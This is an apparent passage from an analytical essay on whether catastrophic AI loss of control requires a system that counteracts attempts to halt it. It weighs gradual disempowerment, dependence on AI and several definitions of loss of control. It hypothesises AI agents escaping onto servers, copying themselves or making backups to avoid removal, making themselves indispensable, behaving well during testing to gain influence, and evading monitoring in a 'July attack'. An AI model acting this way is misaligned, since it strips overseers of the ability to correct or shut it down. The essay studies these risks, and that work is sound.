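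A missile doesn't have to adapt to intervention to be catastrophic, because nobody has a reliable way to stop it after launch. All the useful interventions come before the launch, when someone can question the warning or wait for better evidence.

A government that believes missiles are coming may fire its own before they land, so goal-seeking plays a part in how such a war spreads. But that government is responding to a threat, not working around a halt. If an AI system produced the false warning, it might have no goal beyond classifying radar signals correctly. This case is a better counterexample to Carlsmith's argument than the worm, because an AI that sought no power would have helped to start a nuclear war, and people would have had only minutes to notice the mistake.

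### Halts that nobody uses

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could unfold slowly and in plain view, without any AI system resisting intervention. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, refuse orders or revolt.

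If AI systems did most of this work, people would lose much of that leverage. This could happen without any AI planning it, because a company that kept close human oversight could lose business to one that didn't, and a state that kept people in charge of its army could fall behind a rival.

Attempts to protect people in one area might weaken them in another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income. The citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on taxing their work. The researchers also expect limits on AI to mean giving up some benefits, and the greater the loss, the stronger the incentive to get round the limits. They think such limits would serve mostly as stopgaps.

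Keeping a risky system running can look sensible to the people in charge. Suppose a bank's AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If doing without the system costs $20 million a year, the bank should switch it off. A few years later, after the bank has let go of the staff who could do the work and scrapped the old software, doing without it might cost $300 million a year. The bank would then keep the system, although the risk is the same and the off switch still works.

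*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about organisations that keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it but have no workable alternative. It recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. For the bank, these measures would keep the cost of a halt closer to $20 million.

Relying on AI can make people more reliant on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how, once AI systems set the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up and gradually lose the skills they would need to take over again. There is some early evidence of lost skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on experienced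 programmers who oversee coding agents. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The loss of human control over whole economies remains a forecast, far beyond what these findings show. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that people can still intervene. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade, people would have more time to build the fallbacks.

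Even so, the bank example shows that a working halt mechanism may not be enough. The bank's AI doesn't compensate for interventions, and could even be corrigible, but it stays on because nobody is willing to accept the losses from turning it off.

### Goal-seekers that do little harm

A system can also keep pursuing its goal despite every attempt to stop it without doing much damage. Imagine an agent that escapes onto a few rented servers, where it only solves chess problems and copies itself whenever someone finds it. Nobody would control it, but its main effect would be the electricity it used. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) made the general point that permanently losing control of some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic".

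The harm also depends on where people deploy a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three relevant features of the setting: how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Unlike a customer-service chatbot, an agent with access to cloud computing can create new machines for itself. A company can restrict this access without changing how the AI responds when someone tries to stop it.

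The same report says that to cause what it calls active loss of control, a system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and prevent people from taking countermeasures. The report judged in February 2026 that no current system combined these abilities well enough, partly because agents often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. That limitation seems out of date after the July attack, but the agents involved still lost their access to Hugging Face when the company cut them off, so they were far from able to prevent countermeasures.

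### Rival criteria

Compensation is one of several candidates for what makes a failure catastrophic. Each of them explains some cases and gets others wrong when used alone:

| Criterion | A case it explains | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | An AI that copies itself faster than people can remove it | The escaped chess player, which compensates but does little harm |
| Speed relative to the response | A fast worm that erases disks | Gradual disempowerment, which leaves years to respond |
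| Reach | An engineered virus | Slammer, which spread worldwide but did limited harm |
| Reversibility | A missile launch | A plane crash, which nobody can undo but which doesn't spread |
| Willingness to intervene | The bank that keeps a risky system | Slammer, which administrators were quite willing to block |

Reach and reversibility are the factors that most plausibly belong in the definition of "catastrophic", because a harm that stays small, or that people can soon repair, isn't a catastrophe. Speed, willingness and compensation help explain why people fail to prevent catastrophes.

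Existing definitions of losing control of AI also differ on this question. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition is mostly about whether a system can be stopped. The definition in the International AI Safety Report is closer to reversibility, since it depends on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The report covers active loss of control in detail and has a footnote on the passive kind, in which people rely too heavily on AI.

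*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". This difference matters because responders can plan for a costly incident but can only try to prevent an irreversible one. The paper notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always be a catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no clear, common definition of loss of control in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

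People's willingness to intervene also depends on the failure itself. Administrators could block Slammer with little disruption because it used a port that carried little important traffic. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had used the same port as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. Blocking would have been just as effective against the worm, but much harder to justify.

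### How compensation makes the others worse

A defender of Carlsmith's view can reply that a system that compensates for interventions makes a failure worse by all of these criteria, so the criteria don't conflict.

Take speed first. Suppose the harm doubles every hour and each attempt at a halt takes half an hour, so the harm grows by a factor g of about 1.41 during each attempt. If an attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the k-th attempt is the first to succeed with probability p(1 − p)^(k − 1). By then the harm has grown by g^k. The average over all the possibilities is

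pg / (1 − (1 − p)g)

as long as (1 − p)g is below 1. Here (1 − p)g has the same role as the gain of a runaway loop. At 1 or above, the average harm has no limit except the supply of things to damage.

| Chance that each halt works | Average final harm, as a multiple of the harm at the start |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 42 |
| 25% | No limit until the targets run out |

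If each attempt to halt the system has a 30% chance of working, just over half of failures end within two attempts, with the harm no more than doubled. The average harm is 42 because a few failures last much longer. Making halts slightly less reliable can therefore make the worst incidents far worse while barely changing the typical one. A system that learns from each attempt would be harder to stop than the formula suggests, because p would fall as the incident went on.

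Compensation can also extend a failure's reach. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, and Carlsmith expects a power-seeking system to try to acquire both, partly so that it can run more copies of itself. Those copies make the failure harder to reverse. In one of his scenarios, an AI has made so many back-ups that people could remove them all only by shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. They could still stop it in principle, but doing so might be worse than the harm they were trying to end.

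The cost of a halt also affects people's willingness to order one. A system that wanted to keep running would therefore have a reason to make itself hard to do without. In the bank's case, ordinary business decisions raised the cost of a halt from $20 million to $300 million. An AI that advised the bank on staffing could also raise that cost, and its advice might even be good for profits. Carlsmith also thinks that an AI might behave well during testing because it expects to gain influence after deployment.

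This reply is right about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect depends on how capable the system is. If a halt works 99% of the time even against an agent that tries to avoid it, compensation adds almost nothing to the average harm. Halts can also fail repeatedly for ordinary reasons, such as weak measures or poor coordination, and the formula gives the same result for a given p, whatever lowered it.

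### The claim that survives

A failure can be catastrophic even if the system doesn't compensate for attempts to stop it. A virus can spread too fast to contain, a missile can't be recalled, and people may leave a dangerous system running because they need it.

A narrower claim is still defensible. If people notice a failure early, have measures strong enough to end it, and are willing to use them, but it becomes a catastrophe anyway, the most likely reason is compensation, meaning that the system counteracted the attempt to stop it. This is close to a truism, because those conditions rule out most other explanations. The claim becomes more substantial if we add that a capable goal-seeking system can respond to the attempt by undermining the conditions themselves. It can hide the failure, get around the measures, or make them more harmful to use, depending on which condition the halt relies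 on. A missile or a worm can't choose among these responses. On this version of the claim, compensation deserves special attention because it can turn a failure that people would have stopped into one that they can't.

Kulveit and colleagues would probably still reject this. Dependence on AI also makes failures harder to notice, harder to reverse and more expensive to halt, even when no AI reacts to the intervention. It is fair to say that the economy as a whole compensates, since rivals replace any company that stops and firms look for ways round the rules, but this calls for a different remedy. Making every AI agent corrigible would do little to stop companies and governments from competing, and Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't sufficient. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*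 (2025) similarly treats gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent or event causes. It concludes that much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) rejects the focus on AI behaviour and argues that the limits on what people can do matter more than what AI systems can do. In one of its examples, fake evidence generated by AI swamps a court. The judges lose control of their proceedings because there is too much to check, even though no AI has gained control. Shutting down one of the systems that produced the evidence wouldn't clear the backlog.

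Other experts reject the narrower claim from the opposite side, because they consider catastrophic loss of control implausible. The International AI Safety Report describes them as believing either that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. They see compensation as a nuisance that good engineering can handle. The July attack counts somewhat against their confidence in monitoring, because staff let the test continue after an alert revealed the agents' first message board.
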